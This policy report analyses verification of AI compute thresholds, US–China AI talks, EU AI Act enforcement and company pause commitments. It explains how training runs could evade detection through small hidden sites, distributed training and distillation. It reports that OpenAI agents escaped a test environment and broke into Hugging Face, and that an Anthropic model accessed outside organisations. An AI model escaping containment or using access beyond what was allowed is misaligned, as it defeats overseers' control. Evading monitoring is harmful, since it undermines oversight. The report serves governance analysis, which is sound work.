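Data centres can be identified in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and has to remove the same amount of heat. It usually has a row of cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant, which is unusual for a building of about 2,000 square metres. Smaller sites lack this distinguishing feature.

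| Computing power | Electricity | Cooling visible from outside | Data centres at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

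Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat satellite detection as reliable above 10 MW, but warn that this threshold rests on a single analysis. A more determined search might find smaller sites.

Electricity records have the same problem. A 10 MW site stands out to the power company, though it could be a cryptocurrency mine or a factory. A 0.1 MW site is one of millions of mid-sized commercial customers. If a screening program wrongly flagged one innocent customer in a hundred, it would raise about 13 false alarms among 1,325 large data centres, few enough for inspectors to check in a few weeks. It would raise 10,000 among a million ordinary customers.

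All this assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. Two of the eight proposals they compared included no measures for finding hidden sites.

### A run of 58 days

Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, and a company secretly puts 5,000 chips in one building. Each chip has a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and runs at 40 per cent utilisation:

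5,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

10²⁵ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁸) = 5,000,000 seconds ≈ 58 days

If the chips are similar to H100s, the building draws about 5 MW, half the level at which satellites reliably detect a building. If operators sent their records to the secretariat every three months, a run like this could also start and finish between two reports.

The result depends heavily on the threshold. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, which 500 such chips would reach in the same 58 days. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examined set their ban at 10²⁷, which would take 500,000 chips and about 500 MW. Nobody is likely to hide that many chips in one place. A deal meant only to give warning could therefore start with a high threshold. It would miss the 5,000-chip run, but that run would probably not be a strategic surprise to either government if leading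 companies were training on hundreds of thousands of chips.

Distributed training weakens this defence. Ordinary training needs fast connections between chips, so a company keeps them close together. With low-bandwidth methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and occasionally combines its changes with the other sites'. The company in the example could then use ten buildings with 500 chips each. Each building would draw about 0.5 MW and look like any other small commercial site. If splitting the work made the chips 20 per cent less productive, the run would take 72 days instead of 58.

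Daley treats a training run split among operators with declared chips as an accounting problem. The records have to show that ten operators, perhaps in several countries, were working on the same model. A rule that applied the threshold to each site would leave a gap in scope, which drafters could close by applying the threshold to the total computation used for a model. The flexHEG designers propose hardware that would tally each chip's contribution to that total, but no such hardware is on the market. Undeclared chips leave a gap in coverage, which a better definition wouldn't close.

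Better algorithms weaken the threshold even if everyone is honest. Suppose researchers halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. Two years after the agreement, a model that once needed 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP would need only 10²⁵. If the threshold stayed the same, companies could train increasingly capable models without declaring them.

The obvious fix is for both governments to agree to lower the threshold. But if they lowered it to a quarter of its original level, the smallest run they had to detect would fit on 1,250 chips instead of 5,000. This is why Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to fail first. Inspectors can watch a known chip, or follow a new one from the factory, however low the threshold is. But hidden sites are harder to find when they can be smaller and still matter. Faster chips and distributed training also shrink those sites, even if the threshold doesn't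 change.

Koopmanschap and Barten left out consumer graphics chips, which would make the search even harder. They also didn't consider legal or commercial obstacles, how each government would check the other's enforcement, or what would happen after someone found a violation. Much can go wrong at those points, as it did with Iraq and North Korea.

### Three inspections or seven

Daley argues that in AI, improving one part of a verification system, such as monitoring, can make another part worse.

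He begins with the talks of early 1963 on banning all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so each side needed some right to visit the site of a suspicious tremor. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. If there were 50 unexplained tremors a year and inspectors chose among them at random, three visits would give them a 6 per cent chance of reaching the site of a single secret test, and seven would give them a 14 per cent chance. No calculation could show that seven inspections were adequate and three weren't, or the reverse. In Daley's view, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. Each extra visit also gave inspectors another chance to spy. The two sides disagreed about procedures and wording too, and the treaty they signed later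 that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that required inspectors.

With AI, Daley expects such pressures to reinforce each other. Governments that want more assurance will ask for more data, but even routine data can reveal secrets. A series of reports from chips may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and breakdown records may show how reliable a country's computers are. An analyst could combine these with satellite images, job advertisements and power use to work out when a new model is due. The natural response is to filter the data so that inspectors learn only whether the other side is complying. But filtering leaves some doubt, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more checks, and those checks would reveal more.

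Progress in AI would make both problems worse. Better software for detecting forbidden runs can also extract more secrets from the records, including those inspectors collected years earlier. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the most access a state can safely allow would shrink over time, even if inspectors never asked for anything new.

The layered approach offers a partial answer, because one kind of evidence can replace another. In the 1963 example, better seismographs might have cut the number of unexplained tremors from 50 to ten. Three visits would then have had a 30 per cent chance of reaching the secret test, more than twice the chance that seven visits had before. Similarly, good evidence from whistleblowers could reduce the need for network taps. A whistleblower programme also reveals little when nobody has broken the rules, and intelligence agencies will spy whether or not there is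 an agreement.

Other layers would make the problem worse. Inspectors can check data from a network tap against data from a power meter on the same cluster, but together the data also reveal more about how a laboratory works. Interviews are especially hard to filter, because an engineer who knows whether a run was declared probably also knows how the model was built.

A new layer therefore helps most if it produces a clear answer and reveals almost nothing else, as the information barriers for warheads were meant to do. Engineers haven't finished such devices for AI, and Daley calls it conjecture whether filtering would work against a hostile state. He identifies a real difficulty for designers but doesn't estimate how large the effect would be. The 1963 dispute supports only part of his argument, because it shows that two governments failed to agree on an acceptable level of doubt, but not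 that better monitoring made their positions harder to reconcile.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments held what China's Commerce Ministry called their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during a round of trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). On 25 September, as a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping ended, the White House announced that the dialogue would continue and that the two countries would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Chinese government confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two statements, which are almost identical except that the White House prefers "super intelligence" to "AI". They commit the governments to "exchange views on risks and benefits" but don't mention inspection or verification.

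According to InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House gave no date for opening the channel and didn't specify which incidents it was for or what information the two sides would share. A Chinese commentary, 华尔街见闻's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, suggested that the November talks should settle what counts as a major risk, which incidents a government must report and how quickly. It also proposed consequences for failing to report, which would bring the channel closer to an enforceable rule.

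Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and probably assign technical staff to the job. Institutional inertia can delay such detailed work for years.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, public statements still left unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

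Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, described Xi's remarks more generally, as a call to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included the military understanding. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and they would also have to decide what counts as a "major" operation and how much human involvement is enough (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

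Officials scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Experts expect modest results. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the September summit may already have achieved nearly as much as the relationship allows, though he thinks the talks could still build confidence.

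One reason the announcements came quickly is that they required neither government to reveal anything. A government that receives no alerts can't tell whether there were no incidents or the other side kept quiet. The channel might still create a demand for verification. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asks how either government would convince the other that an intrusion by its AI agents was not a deliberate attack. A phone call wouldn't be enough, but records that the other side could check might be, and Daley's agreement would require companies to keep such records.

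The agreement Daley proposed in August 2026 has not been adopted, and its joint secretariat and trusted monitoring devices don't exist. Three problems remain unsolved: sites below about 10 MW could stay hidden, developers could split runs among several sites, and the threshold loses its meaning as algorithms improve. The dialogue and the incident channel date from September 2026, but by late November neither government had announced a way to verify what the other reported.

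## The EU AI Act: a fixed threshold, late standards and postponed duties

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required AI developers to declare their largest training runs, although the United States and China have not agreed to declare theirs to each other. The Act applies to any company that puts AI on the market in the EU's 27 member states, wherever it is headquartered.

One part of the Act covers *general-purpose models*, which can perform many kinds of task and power products such as ChatGPT. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, supervises their developers through its AI Office. Another part covers *high-risk systems*, AI products for sensitive purposes such as screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness or operating medical devices. National authorities supervise most of these. The Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on schedule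 in August 2026, but six days earlier an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems by at least a year.

### Two timetables

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal regulated AI by its intended purpose and had no chapter on models that could serve almost any purpose. The European Parliament and the member governments added one during negotiations, which ended in a political agreement in December 2023.

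| Date | General-purpose models | High-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | No chapter in the proposal | Commission proposes duties |
| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force | Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for new models | Deadline for naming national authorities |
| November 2025 | | Commission proposes a postponement |
| 27 July 2026 | | Postponement takes effect |
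| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce the duties | Original start for most systems |
| 2 August 2027 | Models from before August 2025 must comply | Original start for AI in regulated products |
| 2 December 2027 | | New start for most systems |
| 2 August 2028 | | New start for AI in regulated products |

The amendment, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed duties but also added prohibitions and strengthened enforcement, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the ban on such images began to apply on 2 December 2026. The Commission had opened an investigation into such images from Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, only that January, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*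 (2026). EU lawmakers can evidently produce a binding rule within a year when they agree that they want it.

The postponement also gives companies 16 more months to use an exemption in the original Act. A high-risk system that reaches the market before the start date has to comply only if its maker significantly changes the design afterwards. Recruitment software that goes on sale in November 2027, for example, can stay on sale without meeting the requirements as long as its design stays much the same. The exemption should cover fewer systems over time, because companies tend to update their AI products often.

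### How a standard makes a duty testable

The Act's duties for high-risk systems are broadly worded. For example, training data must be "sufficiently representative", and a system must reach an "appropriate level of accuracy".

Suppose an auditor tests a recruitment tool on 1,000 qualified women and 1,000 qualified men, and the tool wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the women and 4 per cent of the men. The Act doesn't specify whether the tool passes. The test is also too small, because the difference would typically vary by about 0.9 percentage points by chance. With 20,000 people in each group, it would vary by about 0.2 points, and a one-point difference would be strong evidence of unequal treatment. A technical standard can specify which errors to measure, how many cases to test and how to record the results. It can also set a limit, or require the company to choose one and justify it.

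A *harmonised standard* also has legal force. Once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. An authority can still challenge the company but must overcome that presumption.

Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these documents. In May 2023 the Commission asked them for standards on ten topics by the end of April 2025, and they missed the deadline. The request came a year before the Act became law, so the experts started work while the text was still changing. They could take only part of what they needed from existing international standards, which mostly address risks to the organisation using AI, whereas the Act protects other people's health, safety and rights. The procedure is also slow because national delegations have to reach consensus, and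 many of the experts are volunteers whose employers will have to follow the result. After the committee agrees on a draft, national bodies comment on it, the committee answers the comments, and the members usually vote before the Commission assesses the text.

This is institutional inertia in a nearly pure form, since the standards could be late without anyone opposing them.

Companies then argued that they couldn't prepare for tests nobody had written. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission publicly refused, but proposed a postponement that November. According to Legal 500, the recitals of the Omnibus, which explain its purpose, give late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons for the postponement.

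The Commission had wanted the duties to start once standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Lawmakers instead made those the fixed start dates. This rules out an earlier start, but it also prevents a company with experts on a standards committee from postponing its own duties by slowing the committee down.

### Capture, incapacity or prudence

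The sequence looks bad for the Commission, which rejected a pause and then changed its mind within five months as industry kept asking. The Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself when standards are late, but it chose to ask for more time. It had also missed deadlines of its own. Its guidance on which systems count as high-risk was due in February 2026, and Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still referred to it as a draft in November. The same article reports that Germany had by then set up the national enforcement system that the Act required by August 2025.

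The duties on general-purpose models kept to their timetable, which suggests that the largest AI companies had not captured the process, since they would presumably have wanted relief from those duties. The postponed duties fall on companies that make or use AI for hiring, lending, insurance and medical devices, many of them European. Lobbying by European industry probably influenced the decision, but the missing standards and authorities were a real problem that lobbyists could cite.

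Defenders of the postponement argue, only partly convincingly, that duties without standards would have been unworkable. The EU's data-protection law has applied since 2018 without harmonised standards, and companies have coped with its broad duties, though at some expense. The argument is stronger for products such as medical devices, which often need a certificate from an outside body before they can be sold. If certifiers had no agreed tests, useful products could have been kept off the market. Makers of recruitment software can mostly assess their own products, so they had less need of a delay. Yet the Omnibus gave them 16 extra months and gave makers of regulated products, whose duties were already due to start later, 12.

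Lack of capacity explains more of these delays than regulatory capture does. By July 2026, postponing the duties was probably better than starting them when many authorities were not ready to enforce them. The Commission's avoidable mistake was not starting on common specifications in 2025, when it was already clear that the standards would be late.

### The presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP

The Act relies on a compute threshold for general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies it. A model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video. Its developer has to keep technical documentation, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data.

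Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", which means large-scale harm to public health, safety, security or society. The developer has to test the model, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. For an ordinary language model, the guidelines give an approximate formula:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

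A model with 100 billion weights crosses the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens:

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after the model crosses the threshold or after learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so notice will often be due before training starts. The developer can argue that the model doesn't belong in this class because it is not among the most advanced, but can't rely on planned safeguards to make that case. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument.

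The guidelines tell developers to count all computation that contributed to the model's abilities, with several exceptions:

| Counts towards the total | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Main training run and later fine-tuning | Tests and safety evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data for training, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Training a larger model from which the developer distils this one |
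| | Experiments that only taught the researchers something |

An estimate may be wrong by up to 30 per cent, so a developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. This margin is reasonable for honest error, but the EU still has no independent way to check the figure. In an open letter, The Future Society and other groups complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the signatories want the EU to develop the capacity to verify claims about computation.

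### When a modified model gets a new provider

Companies often take someone else's model and train it further. The Act doesn't specify when such a company becomes responsible for the result, so the Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold, which is reached when the further training uses one-third as much computation as the original training.

Take an original model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP:

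(3 × 10²⁵) ÷ 3 = 10²⁵ FLOP

If company B trains the model further with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, B becomes the provider of the modified model. The original was in the systemic-risk class, so the law presumes that the new version is too, and B has to notify the Commission and assess the new version's risks. If B uses 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it stays below the threshold for becoming a provider and has none of these duties, although that is almost enough computation for a new model to reach the systemic-risk threshold.

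The line is relative because the same modification takes more computation on a larger model. If B can't find out or estimate how much computation went into the original, the guidelines set the line at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. In this example, that is a third of the line that would apply if B knew or could estimate the figure.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes it as exceptional for a modifier to become a provider, and the rule was designed that way. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1 per cent of the original computation, which here would be under 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3 per cent of the threshold for becoming a provider. Fine-tuning on that scale can still remove a model's trained refusals. The guidelines also don't address successive modifications by different companies. If B used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and company C then used the same amount to modify B's version,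 neither would reach the threshold, though together they would have added computation equal to more than half of the original.

The Commission set the threshold high to spare the many small companies that adapt models for ordinary purposes. A second test, based on whether a modification removes safeguards, would catch dangerous cases better but be much harder to apply than a numerical threshold.

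### The Code of Practice

Harmonised standards for general-purpose models don't exist yet either. A voluntary Code of Practice serves in their place for now and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission published it in July 2025, about ten weeks late and three weeks before the duties began.

A company that signs the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, though without the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard provides. The Commission has promised to focus its checks on whether signatories follow the Code, and it may reduce their fines. Companies that don't sign have to explain how they comply by other means and can expect more questions.

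By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, as PPC Land reported, but the law still applies to it. More than 180 organisations have signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, but that code does not address systemic risk.

### What the threshold misses

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". For example, training a student with 70 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If a teacher with 500 billion weights privately generates 2 trillion of those tokens, that adds about 2 × 10²⁴, for a total of about 6.2 × 10²⁴. The student stays under the threshold because the guidelines leave out the teacher's own training, even if that took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

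The law partly addresses this, because its underlying test is whether a model's capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, however much computation it took. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. But under the current rules only the computation figures oblige a company to notify the Commission, which would otherwise have to discover a powerful student model itself. The guidelines treat a provider's later development work as part of the same model's lifecycle. This may help when a company distils its own model, but it doesn't help when one company distils another's. The Code governs what signatories do with models in the systemic-risk class, but it doesn't bring more models into the class.

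**Computation at the time of use.** Many models now work through a problem at length before answering. A model with 100 billion weights uses roughly 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token it generates, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. If the model first generates 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about 100 times as much and may solve much harder problems. None of this computation counts toward the threshold, because the Act's recitals refer to computation spent on improving a model "prior to deployment". A developer can therefore train a smaller model, stay under the threshold and make up some of the lost capability with longer reasoning.

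The guidelines don't count the extra computation. The law's remedy is again designation, and the Commission can also add capability benchmarks to the classification rules. The Code calls for signatories to allow for computation at the time of use when they evaluate a model. This makes evaluations of classified models more accurate, but doesn't affect which models the Commission classifies.

**Internal use before release.** The Act's definition of general-purpose models excludes those used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model also gained access to three outside organisations. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) cites lawyers who think the exclusion puts such testing beyond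 the Act's reach.

In its guidelines, the Commission narrows the exclusion in two ways. It treats internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. It also treats the main training run as the start of a model's life, and expects the developer to assess risks from then on. On this reading, the Act covers early testing of a model the company later sells, but perhaps not of one it keeps for its own research. The exclusion would also be hard to invoke for a model already on sale in Europe. That may matter in OpenAI's case, since Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, identifies one of the two models involved as Sol, the company's flagship.

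The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the exclusion means. The Code asks signatories to run some evaluations during development. This is useful in practice, but the Code is voluntary, so it can't extend the law's scope.

**Military and national security uses.** The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same model to businesses and to an army, the Act still covers the commercial version, but it would not cover a model that a defence ministry builds for itself. Governments chose this exclusion because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so neither the guidelines nor the Code can remove it. The exclusion does little harm to consumer protection, but it would be a serious gap in an agreement between rival states, because governments would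 most want to know about their rivals' secret training runs.

### The Commission's power to revise

The Commission can change the threshold, or add benchmarks to it, by a *delegated act*, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object, normally within three months. Amending the Act itself takes longer. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and it entered into force eight months later, in July 2026.

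The Commission appears not to have changed the threshold or designated a smaller model by December 2026. The law lets it do either to address distilled models and computation at the time of use, but this works only if the Commission notices the problem and acts.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models itself, order a company to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

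The AI Office began with requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first ones to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable, since his firm represents AI providers. Some requests concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office.

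In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). A duty to report can't reveal incidents that a company has missed, and Virkkunen added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

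Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the Commission as investigating the two companies. Virkkunen was more cautious in November, saying that requests come first and that investigations are possible. As of 4 December, the Commission had announced no fine or compulsory withdrawal of a general-purpose model. The Hugging Face attack happened before the Commission's powers began. Under the guidelines, providers that were not fully compliant on 2 August 2026 face fines, so a breach remedied by then may go unpunished.

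Staffing limits how far the Commission can go beyond asking questions. Stan reports that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people in July, roughly one for each company that received a request about training data. That unit is only part of the AI Office. The office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, a lead scientific adviser, and tools for complaints and whistleblowers, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Whistleblowers may be especially valuable because they could reveal a distilled model or an internal incident that does not appear in any declaration.

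Four months is too short to call the enforcement weak. The Commission acted quickly by sending requests within a month of gaining the power, and a regulator needs evidence before it can fine anyone. A better test will be whether the Commission evaluates a model itself if the answers are inadequate.

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 and became enforceable on 2 August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. The standards for high-risk systems were due in April 2025 but were apparently still incomplete in November 2026. The duties that depend on them will start in December 2027 and August 2028, 16 and 12 months later than planned. The guidelines of July 2025 left distilled models and computation at the time of use out of the count, and both gaps remained in November 2026.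 The research exclusion drew attention after the incidents of July 2026 but has yet to receive an authoritative ruling, and the military exclusion has no planned end.

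## Company promises to pause, and the turn to outside audits

The EU can fine a company that breaks the AI Act. In the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, many of the limits on developing dangerous models are rules that companies set for themselves and can change.

The best-known of these rules was Anthropic's promise to pause. In September 2023, the company published a Responsible Scaling Policy that required stricter safeguards for each higher level of dangerous ability in its models. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) summarizes the central commitment as "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

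Anthropic's promise to pause was always conditional. The company could revise the policy at any time, and it had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't accept similar ones. It had also left the safeguards for the most capable models largely undefined, so nobody could say in advance what would trigger a pause.

### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic split the policy into two sets of safeguards. It plans to maintain the first set whatever other companies do. The second set is stricter, and Anthropic recommends it for the whole industry but won't promise to follow it alone. The policy still includes a promise to delay, but only in certain competitive situations, which an appendix describes. The last row of this table covers a situation the appendix leaves out.

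| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a "highly capable" model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk | To match those rivals' safety, delaying if necessary |
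| Strong evidence that a rival has a much better safeguard at similar cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
| A rival is close behind or ahead, and its safety is weak or unknown | No promise to delay |

A model counts as highly capable if it could achieve in one year what took two years at the 2018 to 2024 pace of AI progress. Anthropic decides whether a model meets that test and which situation applies, and concedes that it will often lack the information to be sure. With several companies at a similar level, the last row probably applies most often.

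Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't show that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that it is high either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Second, governments have moved slowly and now put more weight on competitiveness. Third, one company may be unable to meet the highest security standards. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

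The third reason doesn't justify the change by itself. A promise to pause matters most when the safeguards can't be achieved, and Anthropic could have kept the promise and stopped. It argues that stopping would let the least careful developers set the pace, while careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research and influence others. That argument depends on how much safer Anthropic is than the companies that would overtake it, and Anthropic is not a neutral judge of that.

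The old policy had some effect. Anthropic says it pushed the company to build better filters against biological and chemical misuse, which it deployed in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also adopted broadly similar policies within months of the original. But a company could adopt these safeguards on its own. The promise to pause was meant for harder cases, and Anthropic withdrew it before one arose.

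Version 3.0 also introduced public risk reports every three to six months. Anthropic must send a report to an outside reviewer only if it covers a highly capable model and the company has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. Company officials or governing bodies decide whether each condition is met. In February, none of Anthropic's models required a review, although the company was already running trial reviews.

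Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between April and July. A company can therefore change its own rules far faster than the EU can amend a law, whether to close a loophole or to remove a safeguard.

### How two conditional promises can fail together

OpenAI's equivalent is an exception in its Preparedness Framework that applies when a rival releases a high-risk system. When OpenAI added the exception in April 2025, it said that before adjusting its safeguards it would confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

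OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's in one respect. It applies only after a rival has released something, whereas uncertainty about a rival is enough to remove Anthropic's promise to delay.

Suppose companies A and B each have a model they would prefer to hold back until it is safer. A's policy resembles Anthropic's and B's resembles OpenAI's. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for each company, counting both profit and safety.

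| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A 10, B 10 | A 0, B 8 |
| A releases | A 8, B 0 | A 3, B 3 |

Both companies do best if both hold back. But A can't see B's plans, and puts the chance that B will hold back at *q*. On average, holding back is worth 10*q* to A, while releasing is worth 8*q* + 3(1 − *q*), or 3 + 5*q*. Holding back is better only if:

10*q* > 3 + 5*q*, so *q* > 0.6

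If A puts the chance at 50 per cent, it releases its system. Its policy allows this, because it has no strong evidence that B is safe. B then confirms that a rival has released a high-risk system, announces an adjustment and releases its own. Each company ends up with 3 instead of 10, and neither has broken a promise.

More companies make this worse. If A has five rivals and thinks each has an independent 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, which is just below the level A needs.

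The outcome could change if an inspector who could see B's plans raised *q* above 0.6, or if A promised to hold back whatever happens, as Anthropic's original policy came close to doing. If B believed the promise, it would get 10 by holding back and 8 by releasing, so it would hold back too. But if being the only company to release were worth 12 to B instead of 8, B would release anyway, and A would have given up its position without preventing the release. An inspector wouldn't help in that case either, and the companies would need someone to penalise the one that released. Part of the disagreement between Anthropic's critics and defenders is about whether 8 or 12 is closer to the truth.

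### The attempt to coordinate

In 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter calling for the industry to pace its development, though employees can only embarrass their employers or quit, not bind them. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the same call in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet's equipment.

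He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
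3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, a step that the US–China talks have barely begun.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately. The order of the steps makes sense given the example above, because evaluators inside each company could give its rivals a reason to raise *q*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that laws take time while AI advances very quickly, so companies should set standards together in the meantime.

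Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he promised that OpenAI would also adopt independent evaluators with employee-like access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed pacing but thought research was unlikely to slow. He suggested companies could keep new capabilities from the public instead. That would do little about models that escape during testing, as OpenAI's did in July.

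The plan is based on Amodei's argument that a leading company can pull its rivals towards better practices. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's lead also pulls them towards building more powerful AI. He considers the safety standard that Anthropic is racing towards "woefully inadequate". If he is right, the better practices don't make up for the push towards more powerful AI.

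### Antitrust

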